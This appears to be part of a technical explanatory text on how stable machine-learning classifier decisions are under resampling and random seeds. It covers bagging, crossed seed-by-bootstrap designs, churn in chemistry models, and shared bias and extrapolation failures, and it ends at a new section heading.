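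For the hospital, adding 0.6 to the score for "high risk" moves the switching point from 0.50 to 0.20, and the guarantee still holds. With 500 patients and full-size bootstrap samples, a δ of 5% requires an ε of about 0.19. The rule then returns both classes for any patient whose average estimated risk is between about 0.13 and 0.27. That includes the example patient if their average is near the original estimate of 0.22. With ε = 0.05, the band would be much narrower, but the guarantee would allow contradictory answers up to 69% of the time.

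Larger data sets make the guarantee more useful. The researchers tested the rule with a small neural network on images of clothing in ten classes, using 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They averaged over 1,000 networks, each trained on half the data, and set ε to 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.6%. To measure instability, they removed one training image at a time, 500 times.

| Method | Correct class returned alone | Average number of classes returned | Contradictory answers for the worst test image |
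|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Single network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagging, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Neither bagging nor the wider answer was enough alone. Together they removed every contradiction while returning a single class for nearly all images.

The guarantee is much weaker than what a vote share is meant to measure, because it covers removing one training example, not drawing a new training set. The theorem also applies to votes, since a vote is a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. With the hospital's 500 patients and a δ of 5%, the unshifted rule would return a single class whenever the larger vote share was above about 0.57, well below the 0.85 that Cooper and colleagues' rule requires.

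With only two classes, returning both is the same as declining to answer. The approach is more useful with many classes, because an answer of "dress or coat" still rules out the other eight kinds of clothing.

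## Should the data, the random seed or both be varied?

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, whereas fitting a logistic regression twice gives the same one. If the hospital used networks, two trained on the same 500 records could disagree about a patient. A vote among networks trained on bootstrap samples combines this disagreement with disagreement caused by differences in the data. Both matter when asking whether another run of the whole learning procedure would have changed the decision, so the usual choice is to give each bootstrap sample a new random seed. Measuring how much each source contributes requires training networks with several seeds on each bootstrap sample. Estimates vary widely, with seeds accounting for about nine tenths of the variation in some image classifiers and apparently very little in some chemistry models.

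### Why identical data give different networks

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples taken in random order. Some networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines all these choices. In a logistic regression these choices hardly matter, because there is normally a single best set of coefficients and training finds it from any starting point. A network has many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well but treat some new inputs differently, and different seeds lead to different sets. This seed variation caused the conflicts that Black and colleagues found between single networks on the German credit data.

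*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) describes the two sources with a simple model. The prediction of the i-th network trained on a given dataset is

prediction_i = true value + e_data + e_seed,i,

where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero. All networks trained on the same data share e_data, while each has its own e_seed. Averaging M of them divides the variance of the seed error by M and leaves e_data as it was. Such an average is called a deep ensemble. The spread among its members shows only the seed error, so they can be unanimous about a patient whose class depends entirely on which 500 people the hospital happened to treat.

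Using the same seed for every bootstrap sample doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The vote then reflects retraining from one set of starting weights, and another set might have produced a different vote. Since the resampled models should repeat the whole learning procedure, each needs a new seed unless the developers would always reuse the same one.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, one trains models with several random seeds on each bootstrap sample. Suppose the hospital draws five bootstrap samples and trains ten networks on each. For each sample, the table shows how many of the ten networks classify each of three patients as high risk.

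| Patient | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Vote share | Churn, same sample | Churn, different samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

All three patients have the same vote share. The last two columns give the fraction of pairs of networks that disagree, first for pairs trained on the same bootstrap sample and then for pairs trained on different ones. For patient A, only the data matter. For patient B, a new bootstrap sample causes no more disagreement than a new seed does. The counts for B vary about as much as expected if every network had a 60% chance of voting "high risk" whatever its sample. For patient C, the seed alone produces half of the disagreement.

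If p_b is the share of "high risk" votes among all possible seeds on bootstrap sample b, and v is the average of p_b over all samples, then the expected churn between two networks trained on the same sample is the average of 2p_b(1 − p_b). For networks trained on different samples, it is 2v(1 − v). Resampling therefore adds twice the variance of p_b to the expected churn.

The remedy depends on whether the disagreement comes from the seed or the data. The hospital could settle patient B's class by averaging many networks trained on the records it already has. That would not help patient A, whose class would still depend just as much on the choice of records.

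A crossed design is an inefficient way to measure the vote share. For patient A, the ten networks trained on the same sample always vote together, so the 50 votes give only as much information as five independent ones, and the standard error of the vote share is 0.22. With one network on each of 50 samples, it would be 0.07. The earlier formulas for simulation noise assume one network per sample. If the hospital wants both a precise vote share and separate estimates of the variation due to the data and the seed, it should train two networks with different seeds on each of many samples.

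### Measuring disagreement in probabilities

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a crossed design to compare the two sources, but they measured disagreement between estimated probabilities instead of counting votes. Their measure is based on the entropy of those probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k:

I = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities).

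The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty within the individual models. The difference is zero only if all models give the same probabilities.

The coins from the start show how this differs from a vote. The committee split evenly on blue coins and three to one on green ones, so blue is more contested by votes. But I is higher for green (0.123 bits, compared with 0.007 for blue) because the green estimates are much further apart. The two approaches coincide for models that give only probabilities of 0 and 1, such as fully grown trees, where I is the entropy of the votes before any normalisation.

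In Bayesian statistics, I is the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters, which is the amount by which learning the true parameters would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The averages then run over the posterior distribution, the probability distribution of the parameters given the data. This is hard to compute for a network, so Jain and Bates average over bootstrap models instead. They prove that the ratio of the Bayesian quantity to the bootstrap one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. With two classes, both are then close to

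s² / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability and s is the standard error of its estimate. The decision threshold does not appear. If the hospital moved its threshold from 0.20 to 0.22, the example patient's vote share would fall from 0.79 to about 0.50, while I would stay the same.

The proof needs twelve assumptions. The main ones are that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, that the data can distinguish this setting from all others, that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that training finds an almost exact optimum on every resample. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two are doubtful for deep networks. For example, rearranging a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions, so the data cannot single out one set of weights.

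Under these assumptions, all seeds lead to almost the same fitted model, and with enough data the seed component becomes negligible next to the resampling component. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases like those in the experiments, where seeds mattered most. It supports the bootstrap measure for a model like logistic regression, but it can't show that varying a network's seeds approximates Bayesian uncertainty.

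### Where seeds contribute most

To separate the effects of resampling and seed, Jain and Bates first averaged the probabilities over the seeds within each bootstrap sample. The disagreement between these averages is the resampling component, and the disagreement among seeds within a sample, averaged over samples, is the seed component. The two add up to I exactly. For three datasets they trained 25 networks on each of 25 bootstrap samples, and for ImageNet they trained 10 networks on each of 10 samples. They fitted a straight line through the origin to estimate the typical ratio of the resampling component to the seed component.

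Their main experiments use Dirichlet weights, which give every training example a random positive weight so that none drops out. The table also shows their results with ordinary bootstrap samples.

| Data | Training examples | Resampling relative to seeds, Dirichlet weights | Resampling relative to seeds, ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
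| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 0.30 | – |
| AG News, articles on 4 topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ISIC, benign and malignant skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Seeds thus account for roughly 60% to 90% of the total. Using only 2,500 of the CIFAR-10 images raised the ratio from 0.11 to 0.21 but did not reverse the order.

The true ratios are probably a little lower, because an average over S seeds still contains 1/S of the seed variance, and this remainder counts as variance from resampling. When the numbers of seeds and samples are equal and the variation is small, this adds about 1/S to the ratio. The ratio would then be about 0.07 instead of 0.11 for CIFAR-10, and about 0.20 instead of 0.30 for ImageNet.

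Jain and Bates also compared the seed component with the disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble trained on the full data. The ensemble's disagreement was 84% to 98% as large and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order. They suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. But a bigger ensemble can reduce only the seed component, while more data may reduce both the seed and data components. The size of the seed component may also depend on how thoroughly the networks are trained. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained for only 15 passes through the data and classified 83% of test images correctly, well below what networks of this type can achieve.

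### A crossed design on graphs

Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, applied the same split to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Nodes depend on one another, so one can't simply resample them with replacement. The researchers instead kept all nodes, features and labels and redrew the links. They estimated the probability of each link from the links of the 20 most similar nodes, drew 25 new graphs from these probabilities and trained four models with different seeds on each graph.

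Researchers tested graph bootstrap ensembles on artificial graphs that grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes. On one type of graph, total disagreement fell by 61% to 94% as the graphs grew, depending on the type of network, and the measured contributions of seeds and resampling were comparable. With only four seeds per graph, about a quarter of the seed variance is counted as resampling variance, so equal measured contributions would mean that resampling actually contributes about half as much as seeds. The estimate also leaves out variation from labels and features, because the researchers resampled only the links.

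Ensembles of ten seeds on the original graph showed no consistent decline as the graph grew. Meneghini and colleagues conclude that resampling makes the seed component shrink too. The difference may instead come from how they redrew the graphs. They chose the similar nodes using the hidden coordinates from which they had generated the graphs, so the redrawn graphs may contain information that the original graph does not show directly and that nobody would have for a real graph.

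For artificial graphs, the researchers could generate new ones from the true process, which is rarely possible with real data. They compared the resulting spread of predictions with the bootstrap's. On a normalised distance scale where 0 means the two spreads are identical, two types of network stayed at about 0.21 and 0.29 as the graphs grew, but the third worsened from 0.45 to 0.62. So here too, how well the bootstrap imitates new data depends on the learning procedure.

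### What resampling does to a network

An ordinary bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which is a drawback for models that benefit from more data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the paper that introduced deep ensembles, gives this as the reason for training every network on the full dataset. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether the missing examples explained why bootstrapped networks performed poorly. Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrapping gave no benefit over simpler methods. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) objects that their study used small ensembles on problems with little noise and judged predictions one input at a time, not jointly for several inputs.

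This older debate was about whether resampling improves an ensemble's predictions. It doesn't settle how stable the individual networks are, because each network's decisions could depend heavily on the data even if resampling didn't improve the ensemble.

Dirichlet weights avoid losing examples. One draws an independent exponential random number for each example and rescales the numbers to average 1. The weights then have a variance of about 1, as does the number of copies of each example in a bootstrap sample, so a smooth procedure such as logistic regression varies by about the same amount under both methods. About 10% of examples get less than a tenth of the normal weight, but none gets zero. Because every network has seen every training case, there are no out-of-bag votes, and one has to score held-out cases instead.

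The weights also do not prevent all loss of accuracy. Single networks trained with Dirichlet weights classified 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 83% for networks trained on unweighted data. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 55% to 51%. Some loss is expected because a resampled estimate has twice the variance of the original around the true value.

A more serious concern is that the weights may hide some of the effect of varying the data. A network large enough to fit every training example perfectly can do so with any positive weights. Changing the weights then changes the path of training but not the set of perfect solutions, whereas a fresh sample would contain different examples. This may be why the resampling component for CIFAR-10 was less than half as large with Dirichlet weights as with ordinary bootstrap samples. On the skin lesions, however, the choice made little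 difference.

### Chemistry models that change their labels

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied classifiers that predict properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Their nine datasets have between 304 and 4,658 training examples. For each dataset, they drew ten bootstrap samples from one training pool, trained a small network on each sample with a different random seed, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test set.

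Two networks gave different labels to between 8.0% and 21.8% of test examples, depending on the dataset, although their accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average. On BACE, a dataset of potential enzyme inhibitors, 16.1% of labels differed and accuracy differed by 1.8 points. Most of the changes cancel out in the accuracy figure because, in a typical pair, the second network corrects about 9% of the labels and gets about 7% wrong that the first had right.

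Prastalo and Jablonka describe their main figures as averages over three splits of the data into training and test sets, but the figures match the results for just one of them. On the other two splits, the BACE rates were 12.5% and 18.1%.

When the BACE pool grew from 200 to 968 molecules, churn fell only from 18.2% to 16.1%, with some increases along the way. If churn had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, it would have reached about 8%. Stability also differed between classes. In a dataset where 78% of molecules can enter the brain from the blood, predicted labels changed for 5.2% of those molecules and 18.0% of the rest.

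The researchers suggest using churn to decide which predictions a person should review. Ranking the test examples by how often the ten networks disagree puts 58% to 100% of all label changes in the top 30%. No ranking could do better on this test, because the same ten networks define the changes. The paper's summary attributes these figures to a single extra retraining, but its appendix gives 48% to 83% for that case. With one retraining, two networks either agree or disagree on each example, so most of the ranking consists of ties. A single network's uncertainty, which requires no retraining, did somewhat worse than churn. The 10% of examples with the highest uncertainty contained 21% to 47% of the changes, compared with 25% to 60% for the 10% with the highest churn.

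### Does averaging make the decisions more stable?

Prastalo and Jablonka then tested several ways to reduce churn. Deep ensembles of five networks, trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds, barely changed churn on eight of the nine datasets. Bagging five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, reduced it by 40% to 54%.

They also propose twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together on separate bootstrap samples, penalises differences between their predicted probabilities and averages the two. *Bootstrap Consistency Regularization for Stable Neural Network Predictions* (Sood, 2025) had earlier applied a similar penalty to copies of a network trained on resampled batches. Twin-bootstrap reduced churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy can fall much further, since a model can always become more stable if its output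 depends less on its input. It fell by 7.1 points on one dataset of materials, and the same penalty lowered it by 26 points on photographs of birds before the researchers chose a weaker one.

Prastalo and Jablonka define churn as disagreement between models trained on independent samples from a population, but every model they compare draws on the same training pool. Two single networks share about 40% of the pool. The five networks in a bag together train on more than 99% of it, so two such bags learn from nearly the same molecules. Larger bags from one pool therefore agree more simply because they share more training data. Cooper and colleagues' nested bags avoid this problem.

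If predictions from different bootstrap samples vary independently around a common average, the typical difference between two averages of K networks is 1/√K times the typical difference between two single networks. The table compares this factor with the reported reductions, including those for three datasets where the networks predict a number, such as solubility, instead of a class.

| Networks averaged | Predicted reduction | Reduction in changed labels, median of nine datasets | Reduction in numerical differences, three datasets |
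|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 24% | 29–32% |
| 5 | 55% | 47% | 55–58% |

The agreement is close, so averaging over draws from one pool is enough to explain the benefit of bagging. Averaging cannot explain twin-bootstrap's advantage over a bag of two, which comes from the penalty.

The benefit could be much smaller on separate pools. If the output changes smoothly with the data, let D be the variance from the data and S the variance from the seed. A single network trained on each new pool has a variance of D + S, and a bag of K networks has about D + (D + S)/K. A bag of five is more stable only if S is more than a quarter of D, and even an infinite bag removes only the seed variation. Bühlmann and Yu showed that bagging can also reduce the data variation for procedures whose output jumps when the data change slightly, so it may still help these networks.

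None of the paper's appendices tests this. The researchers repeated the experiments on three splits of the data, with smaller pools and with different amounts of overlap between the twins' training data, but they always compared the labels of models from the same pool. A direct test would divide the largest dataset into two halves, train a bag on each and count the labels on which the two bags differ.

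### Why the two studies disagree

Seeds contributed most of the disagreement in Jain and Bates's experiments, yet averaging over seeds hardly helped in the chemistry study, partly because the studies measured different things. Changing the seed can shift the probabilities without moving many of them across the threshold. On eight of the nine datasets in the chemistry study, five-seed ensembles reduced changed labels by at most 7% but reduced a probability-based measure of disagreement by 5% to 23%. Averaging five seeds removes four fifths of the seed variance, and the probability-based measure is roughly proportional to variance, so seeds would account for about 6% to 29% of the disagreement it measures on those datasets. The same calculation gives 56% on the ninth dataset, which concerns the heat resistance of porous materials.

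Most of these shares are still far below the 60% to 90% that Jain and Bates found. The amount of data cannot be the whole reason, because seeds also contributed most with 900 skin lesions and with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The type of model probably matters too. The chemistry networks are small and mostly receive a ready-made list of 2,048 yes-or-no features for each molecule. Leaving out a few molecules may remove most of the evidence about a rare feature, whereas a large image network must learn its own features and can do so in many ways. Neither study tested this explanation.

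The chemistry researchers could compare the effects of the data and the seed more directly without training new models. Their deep ensembles cross five seeds with ten bootstrap samples, but they reported only the averaged predictions. They could measure both effects for every molecule by counting the votes of the 50 networks separately.

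## When do resampled models agree on a wrong or doubtful answer?

Resampling the data and changing the seed varies everything that differs between two runs of the learning procedure. Whatever stays the same in every run can't make the models disagree, even if it makes all of them wrong. The outcome may depend partly on chance, the type of model may be unable to fit the true pattern, the training records may mislead every model, or the patient may be unlike anyone in those records. In each case, a vote share close to 1 can correctly measure stability even though the answer is wrong or doubtful.

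### Noisy outcomes

When training data is plentiful, resampled models can agree on a prediction even though the outcome is uncertain. If each patient in a group has a 0.6 probability of being in class 1 and the threshold is 0.5, nearly every model predicts class 1 for the whole group and is wrong for about 40% of them.

A new predictor could reduce that error rate. If a blood test split these patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25, a model that used the test would be wrong about only 15% of them. The noise in an outcome therefore depends on which predictors the model uses, and resampling the same columns can't show that a useful one is missing.

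Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers using disagreement between models to look for mistakes. Each model's score combined a signal from the true class, an ambiguity shared by all the models and noise of its own. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases. The share of errors they found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when they ranked cases by disagreement between the models' probabilities than when they ranked them by the entropy of the average probability. When the models' own noise varied most between cases, the gap grew from 13 points with 3 models to 57 points with 50. Averaging over more models removes more of their individual noise, so the remaining errors come mostly from the shared ambiguity, which doesn't make the models disagree. Because the researchers built that ambiguity into the simulation, the result shows how large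 the effect can be but doesn't measure how common it is.

Analysts can look at the estimated probability as well as the vote, and check it against outcomes in held-out cases, but this tests only whether the estimate is right on average. With 400 held-out cases estimated at about 0.6, the observed frequency has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The estimate would pass if every case had a true probability of 0.6, or if half had 0.95 and half had 0.25.

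### Shared bias

Suppose a hospital predicts death from a single measurement that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Patients with a value of 1 have a lower risk than those with 0, but the 5% of patients with a value of 2 have the highest risk. A logistic regression can't fit this pattern because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the measurement increases. The fourth column gives the risk estimates that the regression approaches as the training data grow. The last column gives the approximate share of models that choose the class in the fifth column at a risk threshold of 0.20, when each model is trained on a new sample of 500 patients.

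| Measurement | Share of patients | True risk | Estimated risk | Class | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.40 | 0.35 | high (right) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.18 | low (right) | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.08 | low (wrong) | 0.99 |

The models agree more about the small group they misclassify than about the largest group, which they classify correctly. Training on more patients makes the error more stable. About 86% of models trained on 100 patients wrongly call the small group low risk, compared with 99% of those trained on 500 and more than 99.9% of those trained on 1,000.

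Comparing estimates with outcomes at each value of the measurement reveals the problem. The overall death rate doesn't, because the regression's average estimate equals the true average of 25.5%. Among 500 held-out patients, about 25 would have a measurement of 2, and about 12 of them would die, compared with the 2 deaths the model predicted. But with thirty predictors instead of one, the model may fit badly for a combination of values that nobody thinks to check.

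Another check is to fit a different kind of model. A decision tree could separate the patients with a value of 2 and classify them as high risk, and its disagreement with the regression would draw attention to them. The disagreement wouldn't show which model was right, and a tree may disagree with the regression about many other patients because it is less stable. The two models can also share a bias, for instance if both lack the same predictor.

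Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that estimates of epistemic uncertainty based on variance alone are fundamentally incomplete. A model's expected error has three parts: the noise in the outcome, the variance of the model's predictions around their average, and the bias, which is the gap between that average and the truth. Comparing models with one another can reveal variance but not bias, because measuring bias requires knowing the truth.

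They divide bias into two kinds. Approximation error occurs when no setting of the model's parameters can represent the truth, as in the table. Estimation bias comes from limited data and from regularisation, which constrains a model so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. A neural network flexible enough to represent the truth can still have estimation bias.

Their main experiment is a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number:

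y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance x⁴. Below x = 0.4 there is almost no noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations. The researchers draw x from a distribution that puts only about 18% of the examples there, so a training set of 100 has about 18 points with which to trace them. Above 0.4 the curve is simple and the noise is large.

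For networks trained on bootstrap samples, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 500 reduced the average variance of the predictions from 0.006 to 0.003 and the average bias from 0.125 to 0.085. Variance is in squared units, so the bias should be compared with its square root, a spread of about 0.08 and 0.05 respectively. The bias was therefore about 1.6 times the spread, not 20 or more times, as the direct comparison by Jiménez and colleagues would imply. On average the bias also shrank about as fast as the spread, whereas the approximation error of a logistic regression would remain even with unlimited data. Even so, in the hard region the networks could agree closely on a curve that was clearly wrong.

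The bias also inflated the networks' estimates of the noise. On average, the estimated noise variance equals the true variance plus the squared error of the predicted value. Where a network had failed to learn the oscillations, it estimated large noise, although there was almost none. An analyst would conclude that no model could predict the outcome, when a better one could have.

The argument applies only partly to votes. In regression, every bias produces an error of the same size, but a bias makes a vote wrong only if it moves the average estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. For patients with a measurement of 1, the estimate is too high by 0.08. Their class is still right, but the bias lowers their agreement to 0.73 by moving the estimate close to the threshold. So a low vote share can come from bias as well as from too little data. When it comes from bias, collecting more data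 would raise agreement on a correct decision without reducing the bias.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data help only if they are labeled correctly and include the kinds of patients in question.

### What every resample inherits

Suppose the hospital records a death only if it happens on the ward, and half of the deaths in one group of patients happen at home. If the group's true risk of death is 0.30, its recorded risk is 0.15. With enough data, nearly every resampled model classifies these patients as low risk. Held-out records also omit the deaths at home, so testing on them makes the wrong classification look correct.

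Random label errors do less harm at a threshold of 0.5 because, if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, they move the recorded probability towards 0.5 but not past it. At other thresholds they can change the class. If the hospital records 10% of each outcome wrongly, a true risk of 0.15 becomes a recorded risk of 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.22, which is above the hospital's threshold of 0.20.

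Self-consistency is computed without the recorded outcome of the person being scored. Cooper and colleagues consider this arguably a good side effect, since such records may reflect discrimination, but the models still learn from the recorded outcomes in the training set. If police are more likely to detect offences in one neighbourhood, all the models can learn that pattern, and their agreement will be scored as stability.

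Checking a sample of outcomes against an independent source, such as a death register, can reveal label errors. The sample should include cases with unanimous votes, because checking only contested cases would miss a systematic error. If 100 rechecked cases contain no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 3%. Sometimes no better source exists. A second reader of the same incomplete file will lack the same information, and no register lists unreported offences.

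Resampled models can also agree on a wrong answer when the original sample is unrepresentative. Suppose that half of the patients who arrive at a hospital with certain symptoms have a 0.40 risk of death and are transferred elsewhere, while the other half have a risk of 0.10 and stay. A new arrival with these symptoms has a risk of 0.25, but in the hospital's records the risk is 0.10, and no bootstrap sample can contain the patients who left. Riley and Collins warn that the bootstrap examines instability only in the population the data came from, and that any other population requires external validation, which is a test on new data from that population. External validation takes time and needs enough deaths to be informative. It can also miss the problem if the hospital supplying the new data transfers the same kinds of patients.

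Developers of image and text classifiers often take a large network that someone else trained on other data, use it to turn each image or text into a list of numbers (a representation), and train only a final layer on their own examples. Resampling those examples changes the final layer but not the representation, which all the models share. If the representation gives two kinds of skin lesion nearly the same numbers, every final layer will put them in the same class.

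*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) measured a related effect with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The researchers trained final layers on separate random subsets, each with 10% of the data, and tested them on familiar and altered images. Accuracy fell on the altered images, but agreement changed much less. A method that uses the drop in agreement to predict the drop in accuracy was therefore off by 36% on average for corrupted photographs. When the final layers differed in their random starting weights instead of their data, the error was 15%.

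When final layers were trained on one style of picture and tested on others, the errors for three of the four training styles were 78% to 121% with random subsets and 12% to 14% with random starting weights. For the fourth style, the paper gives 3078% and 10%, but the 3078% is probably missing a decimal point.

Random starting weights may add useful disagreement only because training stops early. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) notes that two linear classifiers trained on the same data converge to similar solutions. A final layer trained to convergence would therefore depend little on its starting weights, and most of this disagreement would disappear.

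Building classifiers on several different pretrained networks is another way to expose a shared representation. In the 2024 experiments, ensembles that included several language models predicted accuracy on new kinds of question-answering text to within 2% to 6%. The researchers suspect, however, that those language models had learned from similar text, so they could still share gaps. Agreement also failed to predict accuracy for some image corruptions, with errors of up to 74%. Even a good prediction of average accuracy doesn't identify which individual decisions are wrong.

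Where labels are available, one can count the mistakes that models share. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) calls the fraction of cases on which models give the same wrong answer their "wrong agreement". It found that networks whose training ended in the same region of low error made the same mistakes more often than networks from different regions. The count shows whether a second model family or pretrained network adds independent evidence, but only for the kinds of cases that have labels.

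### How models treat unfamiliar inputs

A logistic regression extends its trend indefinitely. As a predictor moves away from the training data, the estimated log-odds and their standard error eventually grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches the slope divided by its standard error. The vote share therefore approaches the fraction of resampled models whose slope has the majority sign. If the slope for age is four standard errors from zero in a model of patients aged 50 to 80, the resampled models will be almost unanimous about a patient far enough outside that range. Their estimated log-odds spread out, but nearly all of them stay on the same side of the threshold.

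A decision tree's prediction stops changing beyond its outermost split on a feature. If the highest split on age is at 78, patients aged 80 and 105 whose records are otherwise identical get the same class from that tree. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes how a random forest's extrapolations stay close to the values of the nearest training examples. *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization* (2022) finds that a forest's measured uncertainty tends not to grow in unexplored regions, although epistemic uncertainty should. If every resampled model is itself a forest, the models disagree even less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compared sets of ten forests and found that the forests disagreed less as each grew from 1 tree to 64, particularly in the gaps between training points.

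In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If one predictor keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the class scores grow without limit, and the probabilities computed from them level off. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common measures of an ensemble's uncertainty, including the variance of the models' probabilities, therefore settle at fixed values.

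The theorem implies that disagreement can stop rising even as a patient becomes more and more unusual. It doesn't imply that the networks all agree, because the fixed level of disagreement can be high if they end up predicting different classes. The proof assumes that every class score keeps changing with every predictor in the final region, an assumption that fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to an axis. The proof also covers only predictors that can grow without limit, which excludes yes-or-no predictors.

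Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that as inputs became less familiar, networks' outputs drifted towards the best prediction to make without seeing the input. They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images that were noisy, rotated or in a new style. For a classifier, the best such prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the output depended mostly on the network's constant terms.

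Drifting towards the class frequency in the training data makes estimated probabilities more cautious for unfamiliar cases, but it can make the models' votes more unanimous. In the heart-attack data of Riley and Collins, 7% of patients died. If the estimates of networks trained on such data drifted towards 0.07 for unfamiliar patients, all the networks would vote "low risk" at a threshold of 0.20, and the vote would become more unanimous as patients resembled the training data less. With two equally common classes and a threshold of 0.5, the same drift would move estimates towards the threshold and could split the vote.

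### Experiments under changed conditions

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested agreement among three networks in a simulation of a robot pushing a block across a floor. The networks used the same fixed image representation to predict how the scene would change. They predicted positions rather than classes, so the experiment measured disagreement by the spread of their predictions rather than by votes. The table shows the error and the disagreement, as multiples of their normal levels, after the researchers altered the simulation partway through.

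| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the evidence the networks used. Each network received the speed of the robot's arm as a number but did not use the block's response to earlier pushes, which would show a change in friction. Because all three failed to use the same evidence, the researchers don't expect a more varied ensemble of such networks to help. They also found that the training data included no friction between the robot and the block because of how the original software set friction, so resampling those data could not have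 revealed the omission.

Comparing each prediction with what the camera recorded next did reveal the slippery floor, because the difference between them rose to 2.08 times its normal level. A hospital can likewise compare predicted deaths with actual deaths after it deploys a model, but it gets the warning only after the decisions have taken effect.

Agreement has also failed to identify unfamiliar patients. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) left groups of patients out of the training data and tested whether the models were less certain about them. Neither bootstrapped logistic regression nor an ensemble of neural networks detected these groups effectively, and uncertainty was lower for planned admissions, one of the omitted groups, than for ordinary test patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wider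 range of methods on medical records, and almost none gave convincing results.

In the first of these studies, however, the models usually performed worse on the unfamiliar groups with high uncertainty and better on those with low uncertainty. Low uncertainty about planned admissions may therefore have been justified, because a model can classify unfamiliar patients well if the pattern it has learned still holds for them.

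Agreement also appears to remain informative under changed conditions. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), performance predicted from agreement had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.926 on one altered image dataset and 0.979 on another, even though the models' probabilities were badly calibrated on both. A rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, so it would be just as high if agreement overstated every accuracy by 20 points.

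A more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure their distance from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) does this within each leaf of a tree, treating an input as outside the data if it is too far from that leaf's training examples. In the 2020 hospital study, a model of the patients' records, rather than of their outcomes, detected every omitted group better than chance. For a whole batch of new patients, one can use Kang and colleagues' method of training a small classifier to tell new inputs from the training inputs, which has detected no difference if the classifier does no better than chance.

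These checks depend on which differences the distance measure counts. Changing a unit of measurement can make every patient look unusual without changing anyone's risk, and the checks can miss a slippery floor because it looks the same as a dry one. Measuring distance also can't reveal the bias in the three-value example, because 5% of the training patients have the value that the regression gets wrong.

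### Was stability meant to certify accuracy?

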